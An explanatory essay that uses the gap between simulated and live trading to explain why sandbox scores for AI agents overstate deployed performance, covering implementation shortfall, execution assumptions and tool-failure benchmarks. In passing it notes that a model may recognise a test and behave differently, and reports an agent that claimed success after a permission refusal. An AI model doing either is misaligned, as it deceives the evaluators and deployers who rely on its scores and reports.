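# What the gap between paper and live trading teaches about sandboxed agent evaluation

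## Backtests, paper trading, live trading and agent sandboxes

A sandbox is a simulated or isolated environment where developers can test an AI agent without affecting the real world. Developers commonly test agents in one before letting them book travel, answer customers, change software or trade for real. The result is often a single figure. If an agent completes 80% of its sandbox tasks, that figure matters in deciding whether to deploy it only as evidence of what the agent will do with real users, money or systems.

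Investors have had the same problem for decades. They can test a trading strategy on old prices, or on current prices with imaginary money, before investing real money, but the real returns have often been much lower than the simulated ones. Their records are a good place to look for the reasons simulations go wrong. Reading those records requires some trading terms, and the first ones describe what happens when somebody buys a share.

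### How an order becomes a trade

A share has two prices at any moment. *Bid Price/Ask Price*, an entry in the US Securities and Exchange Commission's investor glossary, defines the bid as the highest price a buyer will pay and the ask as the lowest price at which a seller will sell. The difference is the spread. If the bid is $2.98 and the ask is $3.00, an investor who buys and immediately sells loses two cents a share, even though neither price has changed.

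To trade, the investor sends an order to a broker. A market order usually executes at once at the best available price, but that price isn't guaranteed. A limit order sets the worst price the investor will accept, so it may never execute. A fill is the execution of all or part of an order. The SEC's *Understanding Order Types* describes a market order for 1,000 shares placed when the price is $3.00. Too few shares are on offer at that price, so 500 fill at $3.00 and the other 500 at a higher price. If the second 500 cost $3.02 each, the investor pays $10 more than the expected $3,000.

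That $10 is slippage, the difference between the price the investor expected when deciding to trade and the price obtained. It is only a third of one per cent, but a strategy that replaces its whole portfolio every week would pay it 52 times a year, which comes to about 17% of the capital.

### What each kind of test leaves out

A backtest runs a strategy on past market data. It costs little to run and anyone can repeat it, but the recorded prices stay the same however much the strategy buys, and the programmer has to choose the price at which each order would have filled. The day's closing price is a convenient choice, but Xia, You and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Trading*, a survey of trading systems built on language models, warn against this "implicit execution", which skips the delay and constraints a real order meets. Of the 80 studies they found that tested an agent's actual trading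 decisions, 47 reported transaction costs. For the other 33, readers cannot tell whether the published return would still be positive after those costs.

Paper trading uses simulated money and current market prices, so traders can't benefit from hindsight. But the orders never reach an exchange, so the broker has to simulate the exchange as well as the market, as Interactive Brokers' *I Received an Execution in my Paper Trader Account* explains. Alpaca, another broker, lists in *Paper Trading* what its simulator ignores, including an order's effect on the price, slippage from delay, an order's place in the queue, and regulatory fees. The simulator also doesn't compare the size of an order with the number of shares on offer, so it could fill all 1,000 shares in the SEC's example at $3.00.

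Some of these omissions can instead understate a strategy's returns. Alpaca's paper accounts receive no dividends, and their orders never fill at a better price than the quoted one, as real orders sometimes do. A patient strategy that holds dividend-paying shares could easily look worse on paper than it would live.

Live trading has real fills and real costs. But, as *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* (2026) points out, each trading day happens only once, so researchers cannot rerun a result and can compare two agents only if both ran on the same days. A live record of one calm month with a small account is evidence only about calm months and small accounts.

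Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Make Money in Crypto?*, distinguish two ways of making a test more realistic. Temporal realism increases when the test moves from past data to data that doesn't exist yet when the test begins. Execution realism increases when orders are handled more as they would be on an actual exchange. The researchers backtested 32 automated methods of trading cryptocurrency on data from 2025, then ran the better ones in paper trading from June to September 2026. Eight of the methods that advanced were machine-learning models that predict prices. All eight had made money in the backtest, but six lost money in paper trading, over a period in which holding Bitcoin gained 30%. The backtest winner, a neural-network method called GATs, had gained 72% but lost 9% in paper trading.

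Execution was probably not the main cause of the paper account's loss. Yu and colleagues also report a backtest over what appear to be the same summer weeks, in which GATs lost 16%, somewhat more than in the paper account, so the simulator's assumptions about fills were not especially favorable. Good results in 2025 were a poor guide to the summer of 2026, whether because the market had changed or because some of the earlier gain was luck. One summer in one market is too little evidence to show how often this happens, but it does suggest that simulating the exchange more accurately would not, on its own, have fixed the forecast.

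### Return, Sharpe ratio and alpha

Return is the gain or loss as a percentage of the money invested. A strategy that returns −2%, 8% and 18% in three successive years has an average return of 8%. In this example, a risk-free investment, such as short-term government debt, pays 2% a year.

Investors also want to know how much returns vary. The CFA Institute's *Sharpe Ratio and the Information Ratio* describes the historical Sharpe ratio as the average return above the risk-free rate divided by the standard deviation of returns, which measures how widely they scatter around their average. Here the standard deviation is 10 percentage points, so the ratio is (8 − 2) / 10 = 0.6.

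Alpha is the return beyond what exposure to the market, or to other known factors, explains. Suppose the market averaged 7% over the same years, and the strategy tends to move 0.8% for every 1% the market moves. With a risk-free rate of 2%, that exposure accounts for a return of 2 + 0.8 × (7 − 2) = 6%. The remaining 2 percentage points are alpha. Only that part looks like skill, because anyone could have bought the market exposure cheaply.

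Now suppose the three-year record was a backtest that omitted trading costs of 1.5 points a year. Including them lowers the average return to 6.5%, the Sharpe ratio to 0.45 and the alpha to 0.5 points. The return falls by less than a fifth, but the alpha, which is what the investor is paying for, falls by three quarters. A simulation can therefore be roughly right about the total return and still be badly wrong about the alpha.

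The measures can also conflict within a single simulation. In the 2025 backtest by Yu and colleagues, a method built on the language model DeepSeek lost 43% of its money but had the highest alpha, 278%, because its leveraged positions swung so sharply.

### AI agents and their sandboxes

An AI agent is a language model combined with software that lets it act. The software gives the model a goal, carries out the actions the model chooses, returns the results and repeats this many times. The AI company Anthropic calls this software the agent harness. Its *Demystifying evals for AI agents* stresses that a test of "an agent" is always a test of the model and the harness together. If either one changes between the sandbox and deployment, the 80% sandbox result describes a different agent from the one deployed.

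A sandbox for an agent that books flights contains tools, which are functions the agent can call to search for flights or issue a refund. Some may be real tools running in isolation, while others are mock-ups that return plausible answers without contacting an airline. In *Evaluation and Benchmarking of LLM Agents*, Mohammadi, Li and colleagues (2025) expect testers to choose mock-ups or a sandbox for any agent that could change many connected systems. The sandbox also stores state, such as a database of seats and reservations, which the agent's actions change. A second language model often plays the customer.

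The last component is the grader, the logic that scores each attempt, or trial. The grader can be code, another model or a person. A good grader for this task checks the database for a reservation and ignores the agent's closing message that the flight is booked.

The 80% is the share of trials that the grader passed, which doesn't show how consistently the agent passes each task. An agent with an 80% chance of passing every task will pass a given task three times in a row only 51% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). An agent that always passes four tasks in five and always fails the fifth also scores 80%, but it is perfectly dependable on the four it can do, so a deployer would treat the two agents very differently.

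Grading errors can also lower an agent's score. Anthropic reports that its model Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a test of reproducing published research. A researcher then found that the grader rejected "96.12" when the expected answer was "96.124991…", that some instructions were ambiguous, and that some tasks were impossible to reproduce exactly. The model scored 95% after those faults were fixed and it was run with a less restrictive harness.

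Most parts of a trading test have a fairly close counterpart in an agent test.

| Trading test | Agent test |
|---|---|
| Strategy | Model together with its harness |
| Market data | Tasks and stored state |
| Order | Tool call |
| Simulated exchange that decides fills | Mocked or isolated tools that return results |
| Other traders | Simulated users |
| Return | Success rate given by the grader |
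| Alpha | Success rate above that of a simple baseline on the same tasks |
| Backtest | Replay of recorded inputs |
| Paper trading | Run on current inputs, with actions blocked from taking effect |
| Live trading with real money | Deployment with real users and systems |

The row for alpha is the loosest comparison in the table. An agent's success rate includes tasks that a ten-line script could also pass, so a deployer who wants to know what the agent adds has to run that script too.

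### Why finance is a useful comparison

Finance often has both simulated and real records for the same strategy. The standard measure of the difference is implementation shortfall, the paper portfolio's return minus the real portfolio's. Both records measure results in money, so nobody has to argue about whether the grading was fair. People who trusted the simulation lost money because of its errors, which gave them a reason to find the causes.

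A section of US federal regulations that dates from 1981 forbids commodity trading advisors and fund operators to present simulated results without a warning beside them. According to the wording in the eCFR, the online edition of the regulations, simulated results may be too high or too low because of factors such as lack of liquidity, and people design simulated trading programs "with the benefit of hindsight".

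The two fields now overlap in the LLM trading agent, a program that asks a large language model what to buy and sell. Many papers on these agents report backtest returns above the market's, typically over a few months. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (2026) follows two fleets of agents outside the laboratory. In the first, 3,505 agents traded real cryptocurrency that users had deposited, for 21 days. The second ran mostly on paper accounts at live prices, but also traded a small pool of real capital. Neither fleet showed any ability to predict which way prices would move, and the second lost money. These are not the agents from the published backtests, so the contrast does not measure the gap between backtested and deployed performance, but it is a reason not to take the backtests at face value.

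The comparison between trading and agent evaluation has limits, since a wrongly deleted file has no market price and most agents do not compete with rivals for the same profit. Anyone who discounts a sandbox result to estimate the live one has to take those limits into account.

### Six sources of the gap

Someone judging an agent before deployment can check for six sources of error in turn.

1. Execution. Actions may not take effect as the sandbox assumes. Xia and colleagues list rejection, partial fills and timeouts as the failures a trading system must handle, and a flight-booking agent can meet close relatives of all three when an airline's server is slow or a payment clears for only one of two passengers.

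2. The agent's own effect. A large purchase pushes up the price of the next share, and recorded prices cannot show it. Nor can recorded customer messages show how people would have replied to what the agent actually wrote.

3. Other people. Some traders sell precisely because they know something the buyer does not. A language model playing a customer has no such private interest unless the tester writes one in, and it may be more patient and clearer than the public.

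4. Foreknowledge. A strategy's designer knows which shares later rose. A language model may have read about the test period, or the test's own answers, during training, and it may also recognise that it is in a test and behave accordingly.

5. Selection. Anyone who tries enough agents and prompts will find some that look good by chance, as *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* notes of trading benchmarks. A team that tries fifty prompts and reports the best score is partly reporting its luck.

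6. Rare losses. A strategy can earn steadily for years and lose everything in a week that the test data did not contain. An agent that wipes a customer's records once in 10,000 runs has a 98% chance of getting through 200 sandbox trials without doing it.

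## Measuring the gap with implementation shortfall

A deployer needs to know how big a gap is before looking for its causes. Investors measure theirs with implementation shortfall, the difference between a paper portfolio's return and the real one's. The paper return is calculated as if the investor bought every share at the moment of deciding to, at the midpoint between the bid and the ask, without fees. Perold named the measure in *The Implementation Shortfall* (1988), but Treynor had proposed the comparison seven years earlier, according to Leinweber's *Using Information From Trading In Trading And Portfolio Management* (2002).

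### Value Line on paper and in practice

A famous case is Value Line, which ranks about 1,700 stocks every week and also runs a mutual fund. Leinweber gives annual returns from 1979 to 1991 of 26.2% for the paper portfolio and 16.1% for the real fund. At those rates, a dollar grows over twelve years to about $16 in the paper portfolio and about $6 in the fund.

Leinweber attributes the whole difference to the cost of implementation, reasoning that the fund made the trades the newsletter recommended, only slightly later. But part of the difference may have arisen because the fund didn't follow the newsletter's rankings closely. *Winning Stock Picker's Losing Fund*, a Wall Street Journal article from September 2004, quotes a manager whom Value Line had put in charge of the fund that March. He said he had been restructuring it to follow the rankings "in a much more stringent fashion", so the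 fund had followed them loosely for at least some years before 2004, and perhaps in the 1980s too.

The trading costs would also have to be very high. If the fund sold and replaced its whole portfolio twice a year, for example, it would have to lose about 2.5% of the value of every purchase and sale to fall ten percentage points behind. Trading was more expensive then, but 2.5% is more than ten times what a large money manager paid in the records discussed below.

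The Value Line gap therefore probably reflects both trading costs and differences in what the two portfolios held. Similarly, when an agent's harness changes before launch, the gap between its sandbox and live results reflects the new harness as well as the move to live use.

### Accounting for one order

Suppose an investor decides to buy 10,000 shares at $50. The broker buys 8,000 of them at an average of $50.40, and the other 2,000 never fill. Fees come to $400, and the price ends at $52.

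On paper, the investor gains $2 on each of 10,000 shares, or $20,000. The real account gains $1.60 on each of 8,000 shares, or $12,800, and keeps $12,400 after fees. The shortfall is $7,600. Of this, $3,200 is execution cost, the extra 40 cents a share on 8,000 shares. Another $4,000 is the gain missed on the 2,000 shares the investor wanted but didn't get. The remaining $400 is fees.

In general, if an investor wants N shares at price p₀, gets n of them at an average price p, pays fees F, and the price ends at p₁, then

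shortfall = n(p − p₀) + (N − n)(p₁ − p₀) + F.

The missed shares are the largest item here but would not appear in a list of completed trades. Their cost can also be negative. If the price had ended at $48, not owning those 2,000 shares would have saved $4,000, and the real account would have lost $400 less than the paper one. Such luck averages out over many orders only if the unfilled orders are a random sample, and they often aren't, because a rising price is a common reason for a purchase to go unfilled.

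As Leinweber points out, the true cost of a trade is the price paid minus the price that would have prevailed if the investor had not traded, and nobody can observe that second price. Some of the 40 cents counted in the execution item may be due to other buyers who arrived at the same time. The shortfall is a workable substitute for the true cost when averaged over thousands of trades, but a poor one for judging a single order.

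Adding up shortfalls across a whole account can reveal losses in unexpected places. Leinweber analyzed 13,651 share purchases, worth nearly $2 billion, that a large US pension fund made in 1991. The small trades that everyone expected to be cheap and easy caused a disproportionate share of the costs, while the big, difficult orders cost less than expected. He attributes the lower cost of the difficult orders to the attention traders gave them.

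### The same accounts for an agent

Suppose an agent answers customer-support tickets, and each ticket it resolves is worth $5 to the company. It resolves 80% of tickets in the sandbox. The company then gives it 1,000 live tickets. At the sandbox rate, it would resolve 800 of them, worth $4,000.

In live use the agent never attempts 100 of the tickets, perhaps because the software that forwards them loses them during an outage. It resolves 70% of the other 900, which is 630 tickets worth $3,150. Repairing damage from some of the agent's mistakes costs the company $400, leaving $2,750. The shortfall of $1,250 divides up much as the investor's did.

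| | Share order | Support tickets |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted result | $20,000 | $4,000 |
| Worse results on what was done | −$3,200 | −$450 |
| Orders or tickets missed | −$4,000 | −$400 |
| Fees or repairs | −$400 | −$400 |
| Real result | $12,400 | $2,750 |

The company lost 31% of the value it expected, but a manager who looks only at attempted tickets sees the success rate fall from 80% to 70%. The $2,750 is what the company would have earned from an agent that resolved 55% of all the tickets and broke nothing.

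The split between the first two losses depends on the success rate assumed for the missed tickets. The $400 figure assumes that the agent would have resolved 80% of them, as in the sandbox. At the live rate of 70%, the missed tickets would cost $350 and the lower success rate would cost $500, for the same total. An investor can use the closing price to calculate what the missing shares would have earned, but the company would have to recover the missed tickets and let the agent try them to learn what they were worth.

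### Four places where the gap can arise

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) generalize the comparison in *The Sim-to-Real Gap of Foundation Model Agents*. They define the gap as G = ψₛ − ψᵣ, where ψₛ is the agent's score in simulation and ψᵣ is its score on the same measure in the real environment. Using the same measure matters because G depends on which tickets the live score counts. For the support agent, G is 10 percentage points if the live score counts only attempted tickets, and 17 points if it counts all 1,000.

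Liu and colleagues take their explanation of what causes the gap from robotics, where engineers have long trained machines in simulators. They start from the Markov decision process, a standard mathematical description of an agent that observes its situation, acts, enters a new situation and receives a reward. A simulator can be wrong about any of these steps.

An observation gap arises when live inputs differ from test inputs. Customers make typing errors, write in other languages, or speak to software that transcribes them badly. An action gap arises when the agent has different tools to choose from. A sandbox may offer a few distinct tools, while a real company has several that overlap, some without descriptions. A transition gap arises when the live environment responds differently to the agent's actions, for instance by timing out or returning half of the requested data. A reward gap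 arises when the test score leaves out something the deployer cares about, such as delay or expense. The $400 of repairs would be a reward gap if the sandbox grader had counted a harmful failure the same as a harmless one.

For the observation gap, Liu and colleagues cite error rates from a study of multilingual tool calling. When requests changed from English to Chinese, GPT-5's error rate rose from 13.5% to 28.5%, and Qwen3-Next-80B's rose from 5.5% to 46.5%. The models often interpreted the request correctly and picked the right tool, but filled in a value in Chinese where the software accepted only English. Newer models have since replaced both, and the size of the increases may well have changed, but the reversal in the two models' ranking should still worry a deployer. A company choosing between them on an English test would have picked Qwen and given its Chinese-speaking customers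 the worse agent.

These four gaps don't add up to the total, unlike the dollar amounts in the ticket example, because one fault can show up in more than one gap. A slow server can cause a timeout, which is a transition gap. If the agent then issues the same refund twice, the cost of the duplicate is a reward gap. The division is a checklist of places to look, and measuring how much each gap contributes requires changing the sandbox one feature at a time. This division also leaves out selection, which inflates ψₛ even if the sandbox copies the real world perfectly.

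### How much mutual funds lose

Value Line is one firm, so to find out how much investors in general lose between paper and practice, researchers have studied factors, which are strategies that thousands of funds follow to some degree. Each is a paper portfolio that buys one kind of share and sells another kind short, which means borrowing shares and selling them in the hope of buying them back for less. The value factor buys shares that are cheap relative to the company's accounts and shorts expensive ones. Momentum buys the past year's winners and shorts its losers, and size buys small companies and shorts large ones. The market factor is simply the return on all shares minus the return on short-term government debt.

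Patton and Weller (2018), in *What You See is Not What You Get*, compared the returns of these factors on paper with what 4,267 US mutual funds earned from them between 1970 and 2016. They couldn't see the funds' individual trades, so they used monthly returns before fees. They first estimated how strongly each fund's returns moved with each factor. Then, for every month, they estimated how much extra return the funds earned per unit of exposure to each factor. They did the same for paper portfolios of stocks and took the difference between the two estimates.

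Momentum earned almost 9% a year on paper and about 1.5% in the funds. Across Patton and Weller's main versions of the calculation, the gap was 7.2 to 7.6 percentage points a year for momentum, 2.6 to 4.1 for value, and about zero for size and the market. They argue that the true costs for a typical fund are even higher, because funds that are good at exploiting a factor tend to take more exposure to it, which raises the estimate of what funds earn.

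Arnott, Kalesnik and Wu (2017), in *The Incredible Shrinking Factor Return*, applied a similar method to funds' returns after fees from 1991 to 2016.

| Factor | Paper return per year (Arnott and colleagues) | Return captured by funds (Arnott and colleagues) | Gap in points, 1970–2016 (Patton and Weller) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market | 8.2% | 4.1% | about 0 |
| Size | 2.6% | 3.3% | about 0 |
| Value | 3.6% | 2.2% | 2.6 to 4.1 |
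| Momentum | 5.7% | 0.4% | 7.2 to 7.6 |

The momentum result is much the same in both studies. The value gap in Arnott and colleagues' data is small enough to be chance. Their four-point market gap depends on the benchmark. Shares that swing more than the market have historically not earned proportionally more, so a fund that holds them falls behind a benchmark that assumes they do. When Arnott and colleagues used a benchmark built from shares that swing more than the market and shares that swing less, the paper return fell to 1.2% and the funds captured 2.8%, turning the shortfall into a surplus. Because the gap changes sign with the definition of the paper portfolio, it can't be mostly trading cost.

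Arnott and colleagues also found that paper and captured returns moved together, with correlations of about 0.9 or higher for all four factors. Someone who looked only at the correlation would have called the paper momentum portfolio an excellent model of captured returns, although it overstated the average return by more than five points a year. Similarly, a sandbox can correctly predict which weeks will go well, or which kinds of ticket are hard, and still greatly overstate how well the agent will do on all of them.

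### Why traders' own records show lower costs

*Trading Costs of Asset Pricing Anomalies* (Frazzini, Israel and Moskowitz, 2012) found trading costs about a tenth of earlier estimates. It used a large money manager's internal records, covering 5.3 million orders and $721 billion of trades from 1998 to 2011. The records included the prices at which the manager's models had decided to trade, so Frazzini and colleagues could calculate the shortfall on each order directly. It averaged 13 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point), or $13 on a $10,000 trade, and 20 basis points when they weighted trades by value. They concluded that value and momentum strategies remain profitable with tens of billions of dollars invested. Their later paper, *Trading Costs* (2018), extended the data to $1.7 trillion of trades and again found costs about a tenth of others' estimates.

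Goyal, Jegadeesh and Wu (2025) also estimate low costs for some strategies. Those based on financial ratios such as profitability cost 17 to 41 basis points a year in their estimates, if the investor sends each order to the cheaper of the day's closing auction and ordinary trading. But studies that use institutions' own records don't always find low costs. In *Execution Costs and Investment Performance*, Keim and Madhavan studied $83 billion of trades by 21 institutions and found that costs were substantial relative to returns.

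Some of the conflict comes from different units. Frazzini and colleagues' 13 basis points is a cost per trade, and momentum strategies trade a lot. Patton and Weller reproduce annual returns before and after costs from a 2015 version of the same research. In those figures, costs reduce momentum's return by about 3 percentage points a year and value's by about 1.4. The disagreement over momentum is therefore between roughly 3 points a year and 7, which is still large but not tenfold.

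Much of the rest probably comes from what each method counts. Patton and Weller attribute about half of the momentum gap to mutual funds' difficulty with short selling, and about one percentage point a year to the smallest companies, whose shares are hard to buy in quantity. They also link around half of the gap to funds following their own variants of the factor. These explanations overlap, so their contributions can't be added together. Almost none of this would show up in the money manager's records. Its software built a portfolio within each client's limits, including limits on shorting, before it generated any orders. The 13 basis points of shortfall cover only those orders and leave out any return lost earlier.

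The traders differ too. The manager's algorithms place limit orders and wait for other traders to fill them. According to LeCompte, in *Actual Global Stock Trading Frictions*, the manager executed 99.9% of its intended trades in the 2018 data, in slightly less than a day on average, and many investors with higher fees or cruder software couldn't expect the same. About 97% of the value traded in the 2012 data was in large companies, where trading is cheapest. Frazzini and Israel worked for AQR, an investment firm that trades strategies like these, and Moskowitz consulted for it.

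Swedroe's *Trading Cost Truths* reports that the 2018 estimates match average costs in outside data from three brokers and a consulting firm, Ancerno, which together cover more than 2,000 institutions. That makes it harder to dismiss the manager as an outlier. But the match is weaker support than it looks, because most such data record the trades that happened and omit the orders that traders gave up on. *Liquidity Estimates and Selection Bias* (Obizhaeva, 2012) identifies this flaw and includes Ancerno's data, under the firm's old name of Abel Noser, among those affected.

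Her example is a trader who wants 100,000 shares at $40, buys 80,000 at an average of $40.20, and cancels the rest when the price jumps to $45. The database shows a cost of 50 basis points. The 20,000 cancelled shares would have cost at least 1,250 basis points more than the trader planned. Including them at that rate raises the average for the whole order to 290 basis points.

Obizhaeva avoided this problem by studying orders that traders couldn't cancel. When a pension fund replaces one investment manager with another, it often hires a specialist to convert the old portfolio into the new one, and the specialist must complete every trade on the list. Across more than 400,000 such orders from 2001 to 2005, she found that a trade of about 1,000 shares moved the price by an average of 13 basis points in actively traded stocks and 40 in inactive ones. Missing data therefore doesn't fully explain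 the low costs in busy markets. Frazzini and colleagues are probably right about what a large, patient investor pays to trade big companies' shares, and Patton and Weller are probably right that the typical mutual fund has kept little of the paper return on momentum.

An agent's log of tool calls, like a database of completed trades, leaves out part of the shortfall. In the ticket example, a log of the 900 attempted tickets would omit the 100 that never reached the agent and the repairs staff made afterwards, which together account for $800 of the $1,250 shortfall. To include them, the company has to start counting from the full list of incoming tickets, before any software filters it, and continue until the repairs are finished.

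## Varying what the sandbox assumes about carrying out actions

Many backtests assume that every order fills immediately, in full, and at the closing price, although real orders often fill late, only partly, or at a worse price. A tester can find out how much a result depends on this assumption by changing it and rerunning the test.

### What replaces the perfect fill

TradeArena, an open-source testbed for trading agents, replaces the shortcut with a sequence of steps. Its market data comes in bars, each recording the opening, highest, lowest and closing prices and the number of shares traded over a fixed period, such as a day. An order waits a set number of bars before it can fill. It can then take only a limited fraction of the bar's volume, so a large order may fill in part, and purchases can't exceed the cash in the account. The simulator then charges half the spread, slippage and a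 commission.

Xue (2026), in *How Execution Assumptions Change Short-Horizon Sharpe Rankings*, gives the price of a fill as

price paid = closing price × (1 ± [spread/2 + s₀ + κ(q/V) + λv]),

with a plus for purchases and a minus for sales. Suppose an agent buys 300 shares at a closing price of $100. The spread is 20 basis points, a million shares traded during the bar, and the price ranged from $99 to $101.

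| Term | Meaning | Cost in the example |
|---|---|---|
| spread/2 | Distance from the midpoint to the ask, or to the bid for a sale | 10 basis points |
| s₀ | Fixed slippage | 2 |
| κ(q/V) | Market impact: shares filled (q) over shares traded in the bar (V), times κ = 0.15 | 0.45 |
| λv | Volatility charge: the bar's price range over its closing price (v), times λ = 0.1 | 20 |

The agent pays about $100.32 a share. With a commission of one basis point, the $30,000 order costs about $100 more than a perfect fill would.

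Most of that comes from the volatility charge, which depends on the length of the bar. Prices range more widely over a day than over an hour, so the same order costs more in a simulation that uses daily bars, although no exchange charges by bar length. TradeArena's documentation calls the default values stress-test assumptions, and a user who wants realistic costs has to estimate them from records of real quotes and fills.

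### Twelve policies on identical prices

Xue used this simulator to test whether execution assumptions change which trading policy looks best. Seven of the 12 policies were classical rules such as buy-and-hold and momentum. In the other five, a language model gave each asset a score from −1 to 1, and shared software turned the scores into a portfolio. In each run, a policy started with $100,000 and made 12 decisions about two assets with artificial prices. Xue generated ten price paths for each of three kinds of market (calm, volatile, and prone to sudden jumps) and ran every policy on every path under six execution settings. This produced 2,160 runs, and Xue added 302 repeat runs of the language models, for a total of 2,462.

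The table lists the settings and how well the Sharpe ratio ranking under each agreed with the near-ideal ranking in volatile markets. All six settings also include two basis points of slippage and one of commission.

| Setting | Delay in bars | Maximum share of volume | Spread (basis points) | κ | Agreement, volatile markets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near-ideal | 0 | none | 0 | 0 | |
| Default | 1 | 5% | 0 | 0.15 | 0.21 |
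| Wide spread | 1 | 5% | 20 | 0.15 | 0.39 |
| Long delay | 3 | 5% | 0 | 0.15 | 0.58 |
| Low volume limit | 1 | 1% | 0 | 0.15 | 0.27 |
| Harsh | 3 | 1% | 20 | 0.30 | 0.52 |

Kendall's tau measures agreement as the share of pairs that both rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Twelve policies make 66 pairs. In calm markets, tau between the near-ideal and default rankings was 0.82, which means about six pairs switched order. In volatile markets, tau was 0.21, and 26 pairs switched. The 95% intervals are wide and overlap (0.48 to 0.94 for calm markets and 0.00 to 0.52 for volatile ones), so the difference between the two kinds of market is uncertain.

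In volatile markets, classical rules took the top five places with near-ideal fills, while language models took four of the top five under the default setting. The leading policies' Sharpe ratios were too close together for either ranking to support a confident conclusion about whether language models can trade.

The low agreement also came from an unusually small test. With a fixed set of 11 policies in volatile markets, tau rose from 0.24 with two assets to 0.85 with ten, though these intervals overlap too. On real prices for eight exchange-traded funds and Bitcoin, tau for the seven classical rules stayed between 0.71 and 0.90 under every setting. Execution assumptions probably reorder a ranking mainly when the test is short and the top policies perform similarly.

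### Why Sharpe ratios moved more than returns

In volatile markets, the policy rankings under the near-ideal and default settings agreed more closely by total return (tau of 0.70) than by Sharpe ratio (0.21). Total return depends on the portfolio's final value, while the Sharpe ratio also depends on how much its returns vary, which Xue had to estimate from only 12 returns.

For example, a policy that alternates between returns of 0% and 2% for 12 periods gains 12.6% in total, and its average return divided by its standard deviation is 0.96. Suppose a delayed order leaves it holding the wrong asset in two periods, so that one 0% return becomes −4% and one 2% return becomes 6%. The total gain barely changes, at 12.4%, but the ratio falls to 0.43.

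Xue recommends rerunning the whole ranking under at least one plausible alternative set of execution assumptions. Running the test once with ideal fills and subtracting estimated costs afterwards would be less work, but a policy's own fill rate and slippage explained less than 2% of the variation in its loss of return or its change in rank. A policy's rank also depends on how execution affects the other policies. Worse execution can even raise returns. The DeepSeek policy's return in volatile markets rose from 5.0% with near-ideal fills to 7.6% under the default setting, perhaps because some expensive trades never went through. A different fill also changes the portfolio a language model is shown, which may change its later decisions.

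### An 83-point gap in TradeArena

An earlier test on real prices found a much larger difference. In *Representation Signatures and Risk-Feedback Alignment in LLM Trading Agents*, Xue (2026) ran a rule-based agent through five years of weekly decisions on the S&P 500, Bitcoin and Ether. The agent returned 96.5% with ideal execution and 13.6% with realistic execution, where the simulator rejected 62 of its orders. Buy-and-hold returned 14.3% under realistic execution, so the agent's apparent advantage depended entirely on assuming ideal execution.

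Xue describes the agent as the same in both runs, but its holdings would still have diverged because each rejected order changes the portfolio from which the next order starts. The paper doesn't state the delay, spread or volume limit for the historical run, so readers can't tell which assumption worsened the result. On artificial prices, the same comparison gave 48.6% and 42.3%, a gap of only 6.3 points.

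The volatility charge could explain much of the difference between the two gaps. Losing about 0.2% of a portfolio's value each week would cut its five-year return from 96.5% to 13.6%. If the historical run used the published formula, a daily price range of 4%, which is ordinary for cryptocurrency, would add a cost of 0.4% of the value of every trade. An agent that traded half its portfolio each week would lose 0.2% a week from that charge alone.

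Real costs can be far lower. TradeArena's benchmark card compares the simulator with 500 fills from public data on a Bitcoin future, where the median cost was about a hundredth of a basis point. The default assumptions were off by 3.2 basis points on average, and calibrated ones by 0.9. Both historical returns are simulated, and the 83 points are the difference between the return under a generous assumption and the return under what may well be a severe one. A live account's return could have been between the two or outside that range.

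Tests that change one kind of condition at a time are more informative. On the artificial prices, the agent's 42.3% return fell to 41.7% with low liquidity, 38.3% with high costs and 27.6% with long delays, so more accurate data on delays would help most. But in a one-week test on 51 stocks, longer delays turned a 1.35% loss into a 1.96% gain, because the late fills happened to leave the agent with better holdings.

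### When tool calls fail

A sandboxed tool usually returns a complete response immediately and in the expected format, but a real one may time out, return only part of the data, deny permission, reject requests that come too fast, or have an interface that has changed since the tester last checked.

*AgentRobustBench* (Zhou, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) measured how such failures affect 21 models on 199 short tasks. The researchers intercepted each model's first tool call and returned an error instead of the result: a timeout, a rate limit, a permission refusal, a server fault, garbled data or a message that a parameter was no longer valid. The model then had another turn, and a correct retry earned full credit. Success rates fell by about 30 percentage points on average. OpenAI's o4-mini fell from 71% to 43%. Larger models did not reliably recover better. Qwen3-32B lost 38 points, while Qwen3-8B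 lost 29. All 21 models are now small or old, and current ones may lose less.

Zhou and colleagues made the first call fail every time, so a deployer shouldn't simply subtract 30 points from a sandbox score. If one real call in 50 fails, o4-mini would lose about half a point on tasks that need a single call. A third of tasks that need 20 calls would have at least one failed call (1 − 0.98²⁰ = 33%), and if each of those tasks suffered the same damage as in Zhou and colleagues' test, the loss would be about nine points. *AgentCE-Bench* (2026) comes closer to real conditions by rejecting calls at random, and scores fell noticeably even when it rejected only one in ten.

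Some of the 30-point drop may be caution that a deployer would welcome, because Zhou and colleagues give no credit to a model that stops after an error, even if the error is a permission refusal. In *AgentCheck* (2026), which put five agents through identical faults, the strongest agent investigated a refusal and then reported it, while a weaker one claimed to have succeeded. Most companies would want the report. Retrying after a timeout can also be wrong, for instance if the first payment went through and only the confirmation got lost.

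Faults without an error message seem more dangerous. DeepSeek, the best agent in *AgentCheck*, scored 29 out of 40 when tools returned stale, contradictory, irrelevant or empty data, but 76 out of 80 on the other faults. Llama, the worst, scored 13 out of 40 and 64 out of 80. When asked for India's current population, three of the five agents accepted a figure from the 2011 census, although the data included the year. In *ToolRobustBench*, Zheng, Wu and Chang (2026) also found that, across seven models and 15,456 test cases, faults in what tools returned did more harm than the other three kinds they tested.

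Software around the model can recover from some failures. *Right-Sizing LLM-Agent Decomposition in VAT Determination* (2026) describes 3,000 runs in which researchers injected timeouts, false outputs and tool outages into agents that work out value-added tax. The system could repair or replace a failed step. One configuration's accuracy was two points lower with an injected fault than in its clean runs, with an interval from an 11-point loss to a 6.5-point gain. Testers therefore have to inject faults into the complete system that the company will deploy.

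Sandboxes also have accidental faults, which can make an agent look worse than it is. In *MANGO Arena* (2026), a supply-chain simulation, 22 of DeepSeek's 288 model calls failed in the first round. The simulator treated each failure as a decision to order nothing and recorded a rule violation. The researchers now count failed calls separately. *Benchmarks as Software* (2026), an analysis of the Terminal-Bench coding test, excludes the roughly 27% of trials that ended in infrastructure errors. Excluding them makes sense for comparing models, but a company whose live system will have the same errors should include them when forecasting its success rate.

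### Correct intentions, invalid calls

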